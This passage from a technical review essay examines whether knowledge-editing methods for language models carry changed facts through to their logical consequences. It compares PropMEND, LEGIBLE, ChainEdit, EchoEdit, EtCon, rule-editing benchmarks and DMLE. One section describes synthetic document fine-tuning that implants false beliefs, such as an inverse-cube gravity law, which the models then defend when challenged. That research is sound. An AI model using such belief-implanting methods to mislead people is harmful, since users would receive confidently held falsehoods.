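*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) avoids the problem by adding cities instead of changing existing ones. The model never saw the coordinates of the 5,075 cities it was first taught. It learned about them only from the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. These contradict nothing the model has learned, so every question about them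 has one right answer, and a model that places them on its internal map should be able to answer all seven kinds.

Whether the model absorbed the new cities into what it had already learned depended on the kind of question used to train it on them. Training on angles improved its answers to every kind of question about the new cities, while training on distances improved only its answers about distances. Training on distances together with another kind of question gave worse results than training on that other kind alone. In those models, a simple readout trained to locate the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as in models trained without distances. The same model could therefore absorb new facts into what it had learned or keep them separate, and a well-organised map before the update did not guarantee either outcome.

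### Models in which edits did spread

One experiment properly checks whether the model has learned the rule and also tests propagation, with a positive result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, invented 1,000 families of ten people with eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. The training text gave all 36 facts about each family for half of them, but left out everyone's father and mother for the rest, so the model had to infer the parents from facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

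They trained 27 models with 206 million weights each, varying only the random starting point and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and so discourages rote memorising. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, every model did badly on the missing parents. Above 1, some models still failed, while others got nearly all of them right.

The researchers then edited the models to give a woman a different husband, and checked whether the models also updated the new husband's wife, the father of the woman's children, and the new husband's children. Models that had failed to infer the missing parents accepted the edit but made almost none of these updates, while those that had inferred them made most of the updates and also preserved unrelated facts better.

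Their explanation is that the successful models learned to represent each relation as something like a matrix M, where sᵀMo is close to 1 if the subject s and object o have that relation and close to 0 otherwise. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gives one for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father". The better such matrices fitted a model's internal states, the further its edits spread (R² = 0.939).

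The edits concerned families whose facts had all been in the training text, so these models could have stored every conclusion, as Hase and colleagues' model seems to have done. In the successful models, the conclusions changed anyway. This complicates the verdict on stored conclusions, because a model that has seen an answer in training evidently doesn't have to keep it as a separate entry. It would be worth rerunning Iofinova and Alistarh's nested world with a much higher weight decay, since they used 0.01, well inside the range where all of Kim and colleagues' models failed.

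I have two reservations. Each model's reported score comes from whichever layer was best to edit, which inflates every score. The scoring also makes sense only if changing a woman's husband corrects a mistake about who he was all along. If she had remarried instead, her new husband wouldn't become the father of her children.

### What the invented worlds add, and what they cost

The table sets these designs beside the 2023 test.

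| Experiment | Evidence of the rule before the edit | Source of the right answer | Did conclusions follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL | 20% of conclusions right | The stated rule | 9.7% |
| Hase and colleagues | None, since training stated the dependent facts | Bayesian calculation | 1% |
| Iofinova and Alistarh, nested facts | Signs of storage instead | The chain of facts | Practically none |
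| Nishi and colleagues | 94–99% of held-out reversals | The circle, for corrective edits | Not measured separately |
| Kim and colleagues, best models | Over 98% of missing parents | The family tree | Mostly |

The edits spread when the model clearly had the rule, but not when it showed no sign of having it. The 2023 protocol could not have shown this, because almost none of its models clearly had the rule. The five experiments are not a controlled comparison, though, since they used different worlds, sizes and editing methods, and only Kim and colleagues varied rule learning while keeping the facts the same.

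Results from a single trained model can be misleading, even within one design. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on Park's cities that differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses were all within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on a new kind of question, the models' accuracy on pairs of regions that the fine-tuning had never combined ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of them scored no higher than the range the researchers expected without real generalisation. Anyone who trained just one model would have had a 78% chance of concluding that such models can't generalise. The same caution applies to Hase and colleagues' 1%, which comes from one trained model.

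Yang and Park also supply some of the causal evidence that the work on shattering lacks, because they changed a model's internal map directly. The model's accuracy rose from 17% to 90% when they fed it the true coordinates of each city, but stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates between cities.

The order of the training text also matters. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained models on dated biographies of invented people, either in chronological order or shuffled. The chronological models needed 27 to 58% fewer training steps than the shuffled ones to learn a changed or new fact, although both had seen the same sentences. Zhao and Zhu did not test whether the models also updated facts that follow from the changed one.

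The model's small size is the hardest limitation to overcome. Nishi and colleagues' model has to fit 2,048 entities and three circles into 24 dimensions, so an edit to one entity can hardly avoid disturbing others. A large language model has thousands of dimensions, and single edits do it far less harm. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, ROME's edits to GPT-J lowered its score on similar subjects by less than five points. The damage in the circles probably overstates the harm one edit does to a model in use, though not necessarily the harm done by thousands.

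The invented worlds are also tidier than real text. Kim and colleagues' families all have the same shape, and a model sees the same eight relations in 1,000 of them. Real training text mentions Franklin's country far more often than it requires a reader to derive it, and it contains exceptions, contradictions and different people who share the name Franklin. Kim and colleagues say they don't know whether large pretrained models contain the structure they found, and suspect that different kinds of knowledge take different forms. Finding out would require looking for the structure in a large model fact by fact, then checking whether edits spread further where it is present.

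## Do newer editing methods carry a change through to its conclusions?

Newer methods carry more changes through to their conclusions than the 2023 methods did, but often because a program outside the model works out the conclusion or because the question specifies which facts to combine. Kim and colleagues' small models updated their conclusions because they had learned how family relations fit together. An editing method applied to an ordinary language model must work with whatever that model has already learned.

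Most tests of newer editing methods use questions that spell out the steps to the answer. For example, "What is the currency of the country Adam was born in?" gives the steps of finding his country and then its currency. "Which country is Franklin from?" doesn't mention his city, so the model has to know that a person's city determines their country. Only the Franklin question tests an if-then rule in the way the 2023 protocol does. RippleEdits includes both types, and calls the first compositional questions and the second logical generalization.

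### Training an editor on dependent questions

Liu and colleagues built PropMEND by changing what MEND's auxiliary networks learn to do. MEND's training objective rewards the right answer to a rewording of the edited question. PropMEND replaces that term with an average over m questions that depend on the new fact:

L = −(c/m) Σ log P*(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL(P(· | u) ‖ P*(· | u))

P and P* are again the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and c is a weight, typically 0.1. The second term, which protects unrelated questions, is the same as MEND's. If the fact is that Keir Starmer became prime minister, a dependent question might be "What year was the prime minister born?"

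PropMEND also takes its gradient from every word of the new fact as plain text, where MEND uses only the answer to a question, and it edits more layers, including lower ones. These details matter because Li and colleagues had already added conclusions to MEND's objective in 2023 without success. Liu and colleagues tested each change on a lighter version of PropMEND, which got 56.7% of dependent questions right on their own dataset. When they trained it on rewordings instead of dependent questions, the score fell to 10.6%, barely above the unedited model's 8.0%. Using only the answer words for the gradient gave 42.5%, and editing only the top layers gave 41.2%. PropMEND's test was also easier than that of the retrained MEND of 2023, since PropMEND made one edit at a time and the questions on this dataset spelled out the steps from the new fact to the answer.

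On the RippleEdits questions whose answer wasn't in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, and the next best editing method, MEMIT, scored 12.7%. Putting the new fact in the prompt also scored 22.4%, which is still not high.

Some of PropMEND's gain may not come from propagation. On questions whose answers the edit shouldn't change and didn't mention, PropMEND raised the model's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.4%. Changing one fact shouldn't improve a model's answers about other facts. The likely reason is that the auxiliary networks had trained on 3,686 other RippleEdits examples and had learned something about the dataset's questions in general.

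### What happens with unfamiliar relations

Liu and colleagues built the Controlled RippleEdit dataset to avoid obscure facts. Each example is a short story that links an invented person or company to three well-known things. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the USA, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model has to answer questions such as what currency is used in the country where he was born. Because Jacobson doesn't exist, the unedited model can only guess.

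The dataset uses 189 real entities, such as countries and species, and 38 relations, such as "currency" and "capital". Liu and colleagues excluded some entities and some relations from the editor's training. The table shows the percentage of dependent questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
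| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor, more training | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND beats the guessing rate by 56 points when both the entity and the relation are familiar, and by fewer than 9 when both are new. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop, because in the hardest set the unedited model correctly answered 91.1% of the direct questions, such as what currency the USA uses. The test questions weren't much harder to follow either, since the model got 51.9% of them right with the story in its prompt.

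An editor that had learned a general way to connect new facts to old ones wouldn't need training on the particular relation involved. PropMEND seems instead to have learned many specific links. From thousands of training stories, its networks could have learned that text placing someone in the USA should make "dollar" a likely answer to a question about money. The conclusion would then be stored in the editor, which would write it into the model along with the fact.

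The larger version's results support this interpretation. Its editor had 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edited, and was trained on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000. Performance became almost perfect on the familiar cases but did not change on the hardest one. However, 38 relations is a small sample for learning what relations have in common, and an editor trained on thousands might do better.

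The dataset also leaves out half of the Franklin problem. It adds facts about people who were not in the model's training data, so there is no old conclusion to replace.

### Writing the fact where the model looks for it

Shi took the opposite approach and used no dependent questions in training. Shi had found that a fine-tuned model can name a person's new country while its internal state at the words "the country she is a citizen of" still resembles the old one. LEGIBLE, the resulting method, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

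L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the edited model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state when it reads "This is about Japan". The penalty pulls h towards e at the layer where the model finishes using the phrase. A similar term keeps the states for three other people at their original values, so that changing the state for Lena Hart doesn't also change the states for everyone else.

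Shi tested it on the same 213 two-step questions that had exposed the failure. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. CaKE is an earlier method that trains on practice questions written by another language model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

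After LEGIBLE's edits, the models combined new facts with old ones more often than they had combined their original facts. The overall scores are slightly inflated because they evidently count an answer as correct if the model gets either of two wordings right. On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE scored 63% on the fill-in-the-blank wording alone, compared with 51% for the original facts, and 48% on the question wording, compared with 40%.

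This is the best evidence so far that an edited pretrained model can derive a conclusion. The training never mentioned the conclusions, so the model can't have stored them during the edit. Shi also put the old country's state back into edited models at the crucial phrase, and accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%, which shows that the answers depended on the new country being there.

LEGIBLE still damages many other facts. After one edit, Qwen2.5 retained 66% of its facts about other people that involved the same relation as the edited fact, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

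LEGIBLE also relies on the question containing a phrase that refers to the intermediate answer. "Which country is Franklin from?" has no such phrase, so London has no obvious place to appear. Shi fixed how models combine two facts when the question explicitly calls for it. It is still unknown whether a model would apply an unstated rule after the same kind of edit.

### Working out the conclusions before editing

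If a model doesn't apply the rule, a program can apply it first and edit in the results. *ChainEdit* describes an automated version of the forward chaining that Li and colleagues used in 2023. The program searches Wikidata for patterns, which gave 3,120 candidate rules, and prompts the language model to judge which are true or usually true. Suppose, using the paper's names, that an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse, so the program prompts the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits in both that Carol is Alice's father and that Mary is her mother.

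With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised the score on logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. On questions that spell out the route, the score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. MEMIT's success rate on the edited facts fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because it works poorly when several edits are about the same subject. MEMIT-Merge, a repaired version, avoided most of that loss.

The researchers also checked whether the model failed because it lacked a premise. They made one version of the test with only questions for which the model knew the other premise, and another with that premise in the prompt. These are the results for MEMIT-Merge, in percent.

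| Test version | Logical generalization, alone | With ChainEdit | Route spelled out, alone | With ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 19.3 | 61.5 | 33.2 | 39.5 |
| Other premise known | 19.5 | 71.0 | 34.6 | 42.8 |
| Other premise in the prompt | 33.1 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.9 |

Without ChainEdit, supplying the other premise doubled the score to 68.4% when the question spelled out the steps. When the model had to supply the rule itself, the score reached only 33.1%. The model had the edited fact in its weights and the other premise in its prompt, but usually still didn't draw the conclusion. It may have lacked the rule, or its old answer about Alice's mother may have been too strong to override. Methods that help a model combine two named facts don't address either problem.

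ChainEdit succeeds because it writes the conclusion into the weights as a separate fact, so "Mary" is already stored before anyone asks about Alice's mother. The small gain on questions that spell out the steps fits this explanation, since a model that had become better at using the edited fact should have improved more on those questions too.

A second edit would show whether the model derives the answer or stores it. Someone could change Carol's spouse with the rules switched off, then ask for Alice's mother. A model that derives the answer would change it, while one that stores it would still name Mary. The published tests can't show this, because the researchers undid each edit, or each batch of edits, before making the next.

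Storing conclusions also has practical drawbacks. *ChainEdit* acknowledges that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, making 100 original edits at once lowered the logical generalization score from 61.5% to 52.1%. The scores also depend on having the right rules. The researchers mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses, which gives the method an advantage on that test. When a rule allows two incompatible updates, as the rules about siblings do, ChainEdit can represent both, but someone has to choose between them.

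*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* leaves even less for the model to work out. Its editor receives the other changed facts on a chain and coordinates all the edits. On 200 chains from MQuAKE, it achieved a relative gain of 9.4% over the strongest competing method, with the largest gain, 15.8%, on the longest chains. Because the researchers had already identified the facts to change, these results measure how well the method makes several edits fit together.

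### Keeping the conclusions outside the model

*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves the affected facts out of the language model's weights. For each edit, it collects nearby facts from Wikidata and adds some that the model recalls. The model then writes an instruction for updating the small graph these facts form. In the paper's example, an edit to Barack Obama's birthplace leads to an instruction to change his nationality and citizenship too, and to delete facts about his family as irrelevant.

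A planner trained on GPT-4o's output breaks each question into simple steps. The program answers each step twice, once from the graph and once by asking the model with the edited fact in its prompt. If the answers differ, a checker picks the one that better fits the update.

With Llama 3.1 8B, EchoEdit scored 68.6% on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, compared with 58.2% for the best competing method. On two parts of RippleEdits, EchoEdit scored 53.1% and 53.7%, compared with 46.8% and 45.9% for the best competing method. EchoEdit's MQuAKE score fell to 32.8% without the graph, 51.3% without the update instructions, and 56.5% without the planner.

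The language model helps to derive the conclusions when it writes the update, but after that the program looks them up in the graph. This is a sensible way to build a question-answering system, but it gives little evidence of what the model would conclude on its own.

The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, finding the new fact and putting it in the prompt. Singh scored 43.8% on RippleEdits that way with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 16.8% for AlphaEdit. EchoEdit scored 44.2% and 38.9% with the same size of Qwen2.5. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, but they don't suggest that the extra complexity helped much.

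MQuAKE scores can also overstate how well a model carries a change through to its conclusions. In 241 of the 300 two-step cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the answer was the edited object itself, so a model could answer correctly by repeating what it had just learned.

### Training a model to reason over its edits

A model that writes out its steps has a better chance of combining facts, so two groups trained models to do this with edited facts. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights in two stages. In the first, the original model writes out reasoning about the question, and the program puts the new answer at the end. The model then trains on this text, but training stops raising a word's probability once it exceeds its earlier value by a set ratio, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned.

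The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program gives answer i a reward Rᵢ for being correct, tidy and consistent with its own reasoning. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the group).

The reward for consistency turned out to be necessary. Without it, models often gave the new answer and immediately went back on it.

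This worked well for the edited facts. After 1,000 edits in a row, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 73.5% of the edited zsRE questions when it wrote freely, compared with 18.7% with the best older method. Accuracy on the conclusions that follow from edited facts improved much less. These are the percentages of correct answers on MQuAKE.

| Method | Edited facts | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
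|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | not reported | 69.1 | 36.2 | 85.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |

EtCon's two-step score is less than half its score on the edited facts, and about a third of what the model had managed with its original facts. Li, Wang and colleagues gave no reward for dependent questions and suggest that adding one would help. It probably would, although PropMEND's results are a warning that such training may help mainly with the relations it covers. (The high scores on four-step questions are odd, since each extra step should add a chance of error. The questions may contain clues, or there may be few of them.)

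Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train the model once, before any edits. They first train it on solutions, written by other language models, that reason step by step from a new fact to an answer. They then use reinforcement learning on a larger set that includes about 10,000 generated examples. After that, making an edit only requires adding an entry to a list. When a question arrives, a search program finds the most similar entry and puts it in the prompt.

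On Llama 3 8B, this system scored 92.0% on the measure that Fu and colleagues use for MQuAKE's multi-step questions. IKE, which also puts new facts in the prompt, scored 65.4%. On CounterFact, the system gave the new answer to 93.6% of edited questions with training and 55.1% without it.

However, the training set includes the first 2,000 entries of MQuAKE, so the model was trained on that dataset's relations and style of question. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Fu and colleagues report that AlphaEdit scores 73.6% on MQuAKE, but Shi, Huang and colleagues report 7.4%, and Li, Wang and colleagues report between 9.5% and 13.9%, all with models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Differences in scoring must account for much of that gap.

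Of the methods described so far, this one comes closest to having the model derive its conclusions as a person would. The new conclusion isn't stored anywhere, so it can't go out of date when Franklin moves again. But the search program has to find the right fact. Retrieving only the most similar entry isn't enough if both of a conclusion's premises have changed, as happened to most conclusions in the 2023 test.

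### Training on thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a fact by training it on many documents written as if the fact were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision about a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote a long description of a world in which it was true, then 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on all of them.

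They wanted to measure what they call belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Three of their tests concern consequences. In one example, the false fact is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

- **Tasks:** the model writes code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications:** it answers a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, with no mention of the false fact.
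- **Estimates:** it works out a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature.

The researchers used another language model to classify each answer as fitting the false world or the real one, and dropped answers that did not clearly fit either. They also tested the unedited model, which already gave many answers that fitted the false claims about events after its training data ended. Agreement with those claims after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit had any effect.

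Training on documents and persuasive prompting both changed the model's answers to these indirect questions, though less well for the most absurd facts. AlphaEdit, applied to the same descriptions one sentence at a time, mostly failed, often instilling one aspect of the false world without the rest. The prompted model gave up the false fact when challenged, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Even so, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

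These consequences are much more distant than Franklin's country, and the model is far larger than those in the other editing experiments. But the documents may have stated the conclusions. The descriptions they were based on deliberately included implications of the false fact, and some of the 40,000 documents on hotter ovens very likely discussed kitchen safety. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than rewordings of the description, possibly because they teach a fact more thoroughly or because they state more of its consequences. The documents are less likely to have mentioned a bakery's maintenance budget, so the estimates are better evidence of derivation than the safety rules are.

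Researchers could check this directly, since they have every document. They could search for each tested consequence, remove the documents that state it, and train again.

### New facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) avoid part of this problem in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. They then put a new false fact in the field and tested the model as usual. The model hadn't been trained on any documents about that fact, so it couldn't have memorised the fact's consequences from them.

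One new fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One question about its consequences was which national capital in North America is the highest. Qwen3-8B used new facts to answer such questions and make estimates nearly as often as models trained separately on documents about each fact. It did worse with claims about events after its training data ended, and it abandoned new facts more readily when challenged.

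On simple questions about a new fact, the score rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But an answer counted only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original model often acted on the fact but said where it came from, and those answers scored zero even though the inference was sound. In a smaller experiment that measured the two separately, training raised the share of answers that acted on a new fact from 30% to 57%, and the share that also didn't cite the prompt from 8% to 32%. So training made the model use new facts more often, though by less than the main figures suggest.

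This method kept improving on new facts with more training, unlike PropMEND in its hardest case. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts and covered the same 31 subject areas. The model also had the fact in its prompt when it answered.

Sutradhar and Roger also found damage that ordinary accuracy tests missed. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. The model trained on many facts kept most of that ability. Testing only the consequences of an edit wouldn't reveal this difference.

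### Has anyone run the full test on a frontier model?

None of the studies cited here ran the full establish-then-update test on a current frontier model. The largest model any of them edited was Llama 3.3 70B, and most of the edited models had between 1 and 14 billion weights. Greenblatt tested frontier models on two-step questions, but did not edit the models.

Several studies include parts of the test. Shi recorded which facts each model could combine before the edit, *ChainEdit* has a version limited to premises the model knew, and Slocum and colleagues had baseline answers. But none taught the model a new rule and confirmed that it could apply the rule to held-out cases before changing the facts. They relied on rules that the model might have learned in its original training, or on questions that didn't require the rule.

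Closed weights are an obstacle for outside researchers, but the protocol scores only a model's answers, so anyone could run a version with the facts and the rule in the prompt. Synthetic documents would work well for testing facts in the weights. A developer could train the model on documents about invented people and the arbitrary rule about red and blue cards, leaving out the card colours of half the people. If the model could name the missing colours, the developer could add documents in which some of the same people move to new cities, again without mentioning their cards.

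## What happens when the rule is edited instead of the facts?

The Franklin test can also run in reverse. Researchers change the rule, leave every fact alone, and check whether the conclusions change.

Suppose an invented rule is that people from British cities carry red cards and people from American cities carry blue ones. The training text gives the home city of four people but the card colour of only two. An editor then swaps the colours in the rule without naming anybody.

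| Person | City | Card stated in training? | Right card before | Right card after | Model that stored the stated cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | London | Yes | Red | Blue | Red |
| Franklin | New York | Yes | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Ada | London | No | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Ben | New York | No | Blue | Red | Red |

The model in the last column has learned the rule and applies it to Ada and Ben, but it recalls stored conclusions for the other two cards. The swap shows, for each person, whether the model applies the rule or recalls a conclusion.

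Moving Turing to New York should also turn his card blue, but that edit is about Turing. An editor that disturbs whatever the model associates with his name could change his card without using any rule, and with only two colours, the change would count as correct. The swap doesn't mention him and leaves everyone's home city unchanged. It also contains both colours, so repeating a word from the edit doesn't help the model choose between them. A failure is still ambiguous because the new rule may not have taken hold, or the model may be unable to combine it with a fact in its weights.

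No study described here runs this test in full, but four come close.

### Changing a definition

A definition is somewhat like a rule because it determines what belongs to a category. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) replaced the definition of each of 452 concepts with that of another concept. If "publisher" is given the definition of "skyscraper", the model should no longer classify Victoria University Press as a publisher. They looked for members that the model already placed in the concept, which is part of an establish phase.

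After a concept's definition was edited, the models still accepted most of its old members. When the new definition came from a related concept, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 100% on the definitions but dropped only 0.66% of the old members. ROME scored 92.46% and dropped 32.74%. When GPT-J was given the new definition in its prompt, its figure for dropped members was −18.14%, which means it accepted more members after the edit than before. It therefore can't have accepted all of them at the start, which casts doubt on the check of prior knowledge.

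*RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also tested the opposite, whether members of the other concept now belong. With ROME, Llama-2-7B dropped 40.71% of the old members but accepted only 19.47% of the new ones. With the new definition in its prompt, Mistral 7B accepted 94.25% of the new members but dropped only 0.44% of the old ones. Neither model replaced one category with the other. Mistral may have added the new definition to the old one, or it may have been biased towards answering "yes".

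### Rules from law, medicine and history

In *RuleEdit*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) aimed to replace many separate edits with a single edit to a rule. If a drink-driving penalty changes, editing the rule should update every case it covers and avoid the damage to the model that builds up over many edits.

Their benchmark has three parts. For law, GPT-4o-mini used a Chinese legal dataset to write rules and about ten cases for each. For medicine, it listed drugs belonging to 480 classes. For history, the researchers took dated facts from ATOKE, the dataset that had shown how editing erases a model's knowledge of past facts, and asked about shorter periods within those dates. A mixed set has 9,450 rules and 90,675 cases.

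| Part | Rule | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Intentionally destroying property of significant value brings up to three years in prison, detention or a fine | Tom destroys property worth $10,000 or more |
| Medicine | Anticoagulants prevent blood clots | Warfarin is an anticoagulant. What is its effect? |
| History | Giorgio Morini played for A.C. Milan from 1976 to 1981 | Which club was he with from 1979 to 1980? |

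The historical "rule" is a fact with dates. The medical question states that warfarin is an anticoagulant, so the model needs only the rule from the edit.

The Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE) method leaves the language model's weights unchanged. One network compresses each new rule into a set of vectors and stores them in a "RuleBank". For each question, a second network weights the stored rules by relevance and combines them into a prefix. At every layer, the language model's attention mechanism treats this prefix as if it were text before the question.

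The researchers train both networks beforehand on 90% of the rules, with the objective

L = L_rule + 0.1 · L_reworded + 0.1 · L_cases.

Each term penalises wrong answers to one kind of question. The last term trains the networks directly on answering cases, much as PropMEND trains on dependent questions. The researchers then test RTE on the remaining rules. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for Llama-2-7B after it had received all the test rules in the mixed set. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

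| Method | Rule | Reworded rule | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| LoRA | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| RTE | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| RTE without its prefix | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

GRACE reproduced the rules well when the wording matched but could do almost nothing else with them, which shows how little "learning" a rule can mean. RTE beat the next best method on cases by 28.1 points.

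But in every example that Zhou and colleagues print, the case has the same answer as the rule. A model can therefore get warfarin right without applying the rule, by repeating "blood clot prevention" because the question resembles the one about anticoagulants. ROME's early scores are consistent with this. After three edits it scored 95.3% on the cases, compared with 68.7% for RTE, even though ROME is not known for carrying edits through to their consequences. These scores are rough, because three rules come with only about 30 cases. RTE's advantage is that it still works after hundreds of edits.

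The three measures also don't include any cases that the rule should not affect, so a model that answered "blood clot prevention" for insulin would not score any lower.

RTE got 15.20% of the legal cases exactly right but only 8.85% of the rules, so the model probably got some cases right without being able to state the rule behind them.

### One rule in three forms

Mathematics is a harder test, because a formula gives different answers for different numbers. In 2026, Zhang, Hou and colleagues built a benchmark of 80 geometry rules, also called RuleEdit but unrelated to the legal and medical one. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended it to RuleEdit-200, which has 200 rules from mathematics and physics.

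Each rule appears as a formula, a description and a numerical case, and each edit makes the rule false. The geometric mean of two numbers, for example, is the square root of their product. The edit changes it as follows:

- **Formula:** G = √(a + b).
- **Description:** taking the square root of the sum of the numbers.
- **Numerical case:** for 16 and 9, G = √(16 + 9) = 5.

The false rules are a strength of the design. The true geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 12, so a model that relies on its original training will get that case wrong. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote the samples from a template, and one annotator checked them all.

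### Which layers matter for which form

Wang, Zhao and colleagues first used causal tracing, the method from the Space Needle study, to look for where models store these rules. This time they scrambled the name of the rule, such as "geometric mean", with noise and compared how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored each layer. The layers with the strongest effects differed between the forms.

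| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Numerical cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

In all four models, which have 28 or 32 layers, formulas and descriptions depend most on early layers, while numerical cases depend most on middle layers. This suggests that the models don't store "geometric mean" in a single place where one edit could change all three.

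The difference could also come from producing numbers, whatever the rule, since the answer to a case is a number and the answer to a formula question is a string of symbols. It is unclear how many of the rules the models knew. Before its edit, GPT-J answered one wording of the question about the geometric mean with "a x b", leaving out the square root. Tracing an answer that a model wouldn't have given may not show where it stores the rule. The 1,000 prompts for each form are 200 prompts copied five times, which reduces random noise in the average but adds no new rules.

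### Editing two groups of layers

The tracing results led to Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), which builds on MEMIT and likewise fits feed-forward weights W to pairs of keys k and values v. For formulas and descriptions together, it minimises

Σ ‖W k_formula − v_formula‖² + Σ ‖W k_description − v_description‖²

and applies the change to the early layers. For numerical cases it minimises Σ ‖W k_case − v_case‖² separately and applies that change to the middle layers.

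The two most important scores measure whether the model applies the new rule to numbers and whether its formula, description and numerical answers agree with the new rule. DMLE beat the strongest competitor by an average of 13.91 points on the first and 50.19 on the second. In every case, that competitor was putting the edit in the prompt. The gains varied widely, and on numerical cases the gain was 28 points for GPT-J but less than 3 for Llama 3.

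The comparison was also uneven. DMLE edited all three forms of each rule together, whereas the other methods edited each form separately and Wang, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results. A method given only the formula therefore had to infer the description, which DMLE had already been given. Their follow-up experiment shows how much this matters. The middle row gives the results of editing all three forms in one block of layers, as MEMIT would.

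| Edit | Qwen2-7B, cases (%) | Qwen2-7B, agreement (%) | Llama 3 8B, cases (%) | Llama 3 8B, agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form independently | 39.92 | 19.63 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
| All three forms, one block of layers | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| DMLE | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

On Qwen2-7B, agreement rose by 68 points from MEMIT to DMLE. Editing in all three forms accounted for 63 of those points, and the choice of layers added the other five. The choice of layers mattered more for the numerical cases, where it accounted for 14 of the 25 points gained on Qwen2-7B and 6 of the 15 on Llama 3. That is decent evidence that cases benefit from their own edit in the middle layers. Swapping the two groups of layers would show whether those particular layers matter or whether any second group would help. This is worth checking because *Does Localization Inform Editing?*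 found that the place where tracing locates a fact is often not the best place to edit it.

DMLE's edits also changed answers to questions they should not have affected, and its scores on those questions ranged from 34% to 52%. The edited GPT-J began to write about the geometric mean when asked for the formula of the arithmetic mean.

### Did the edit contain the test?

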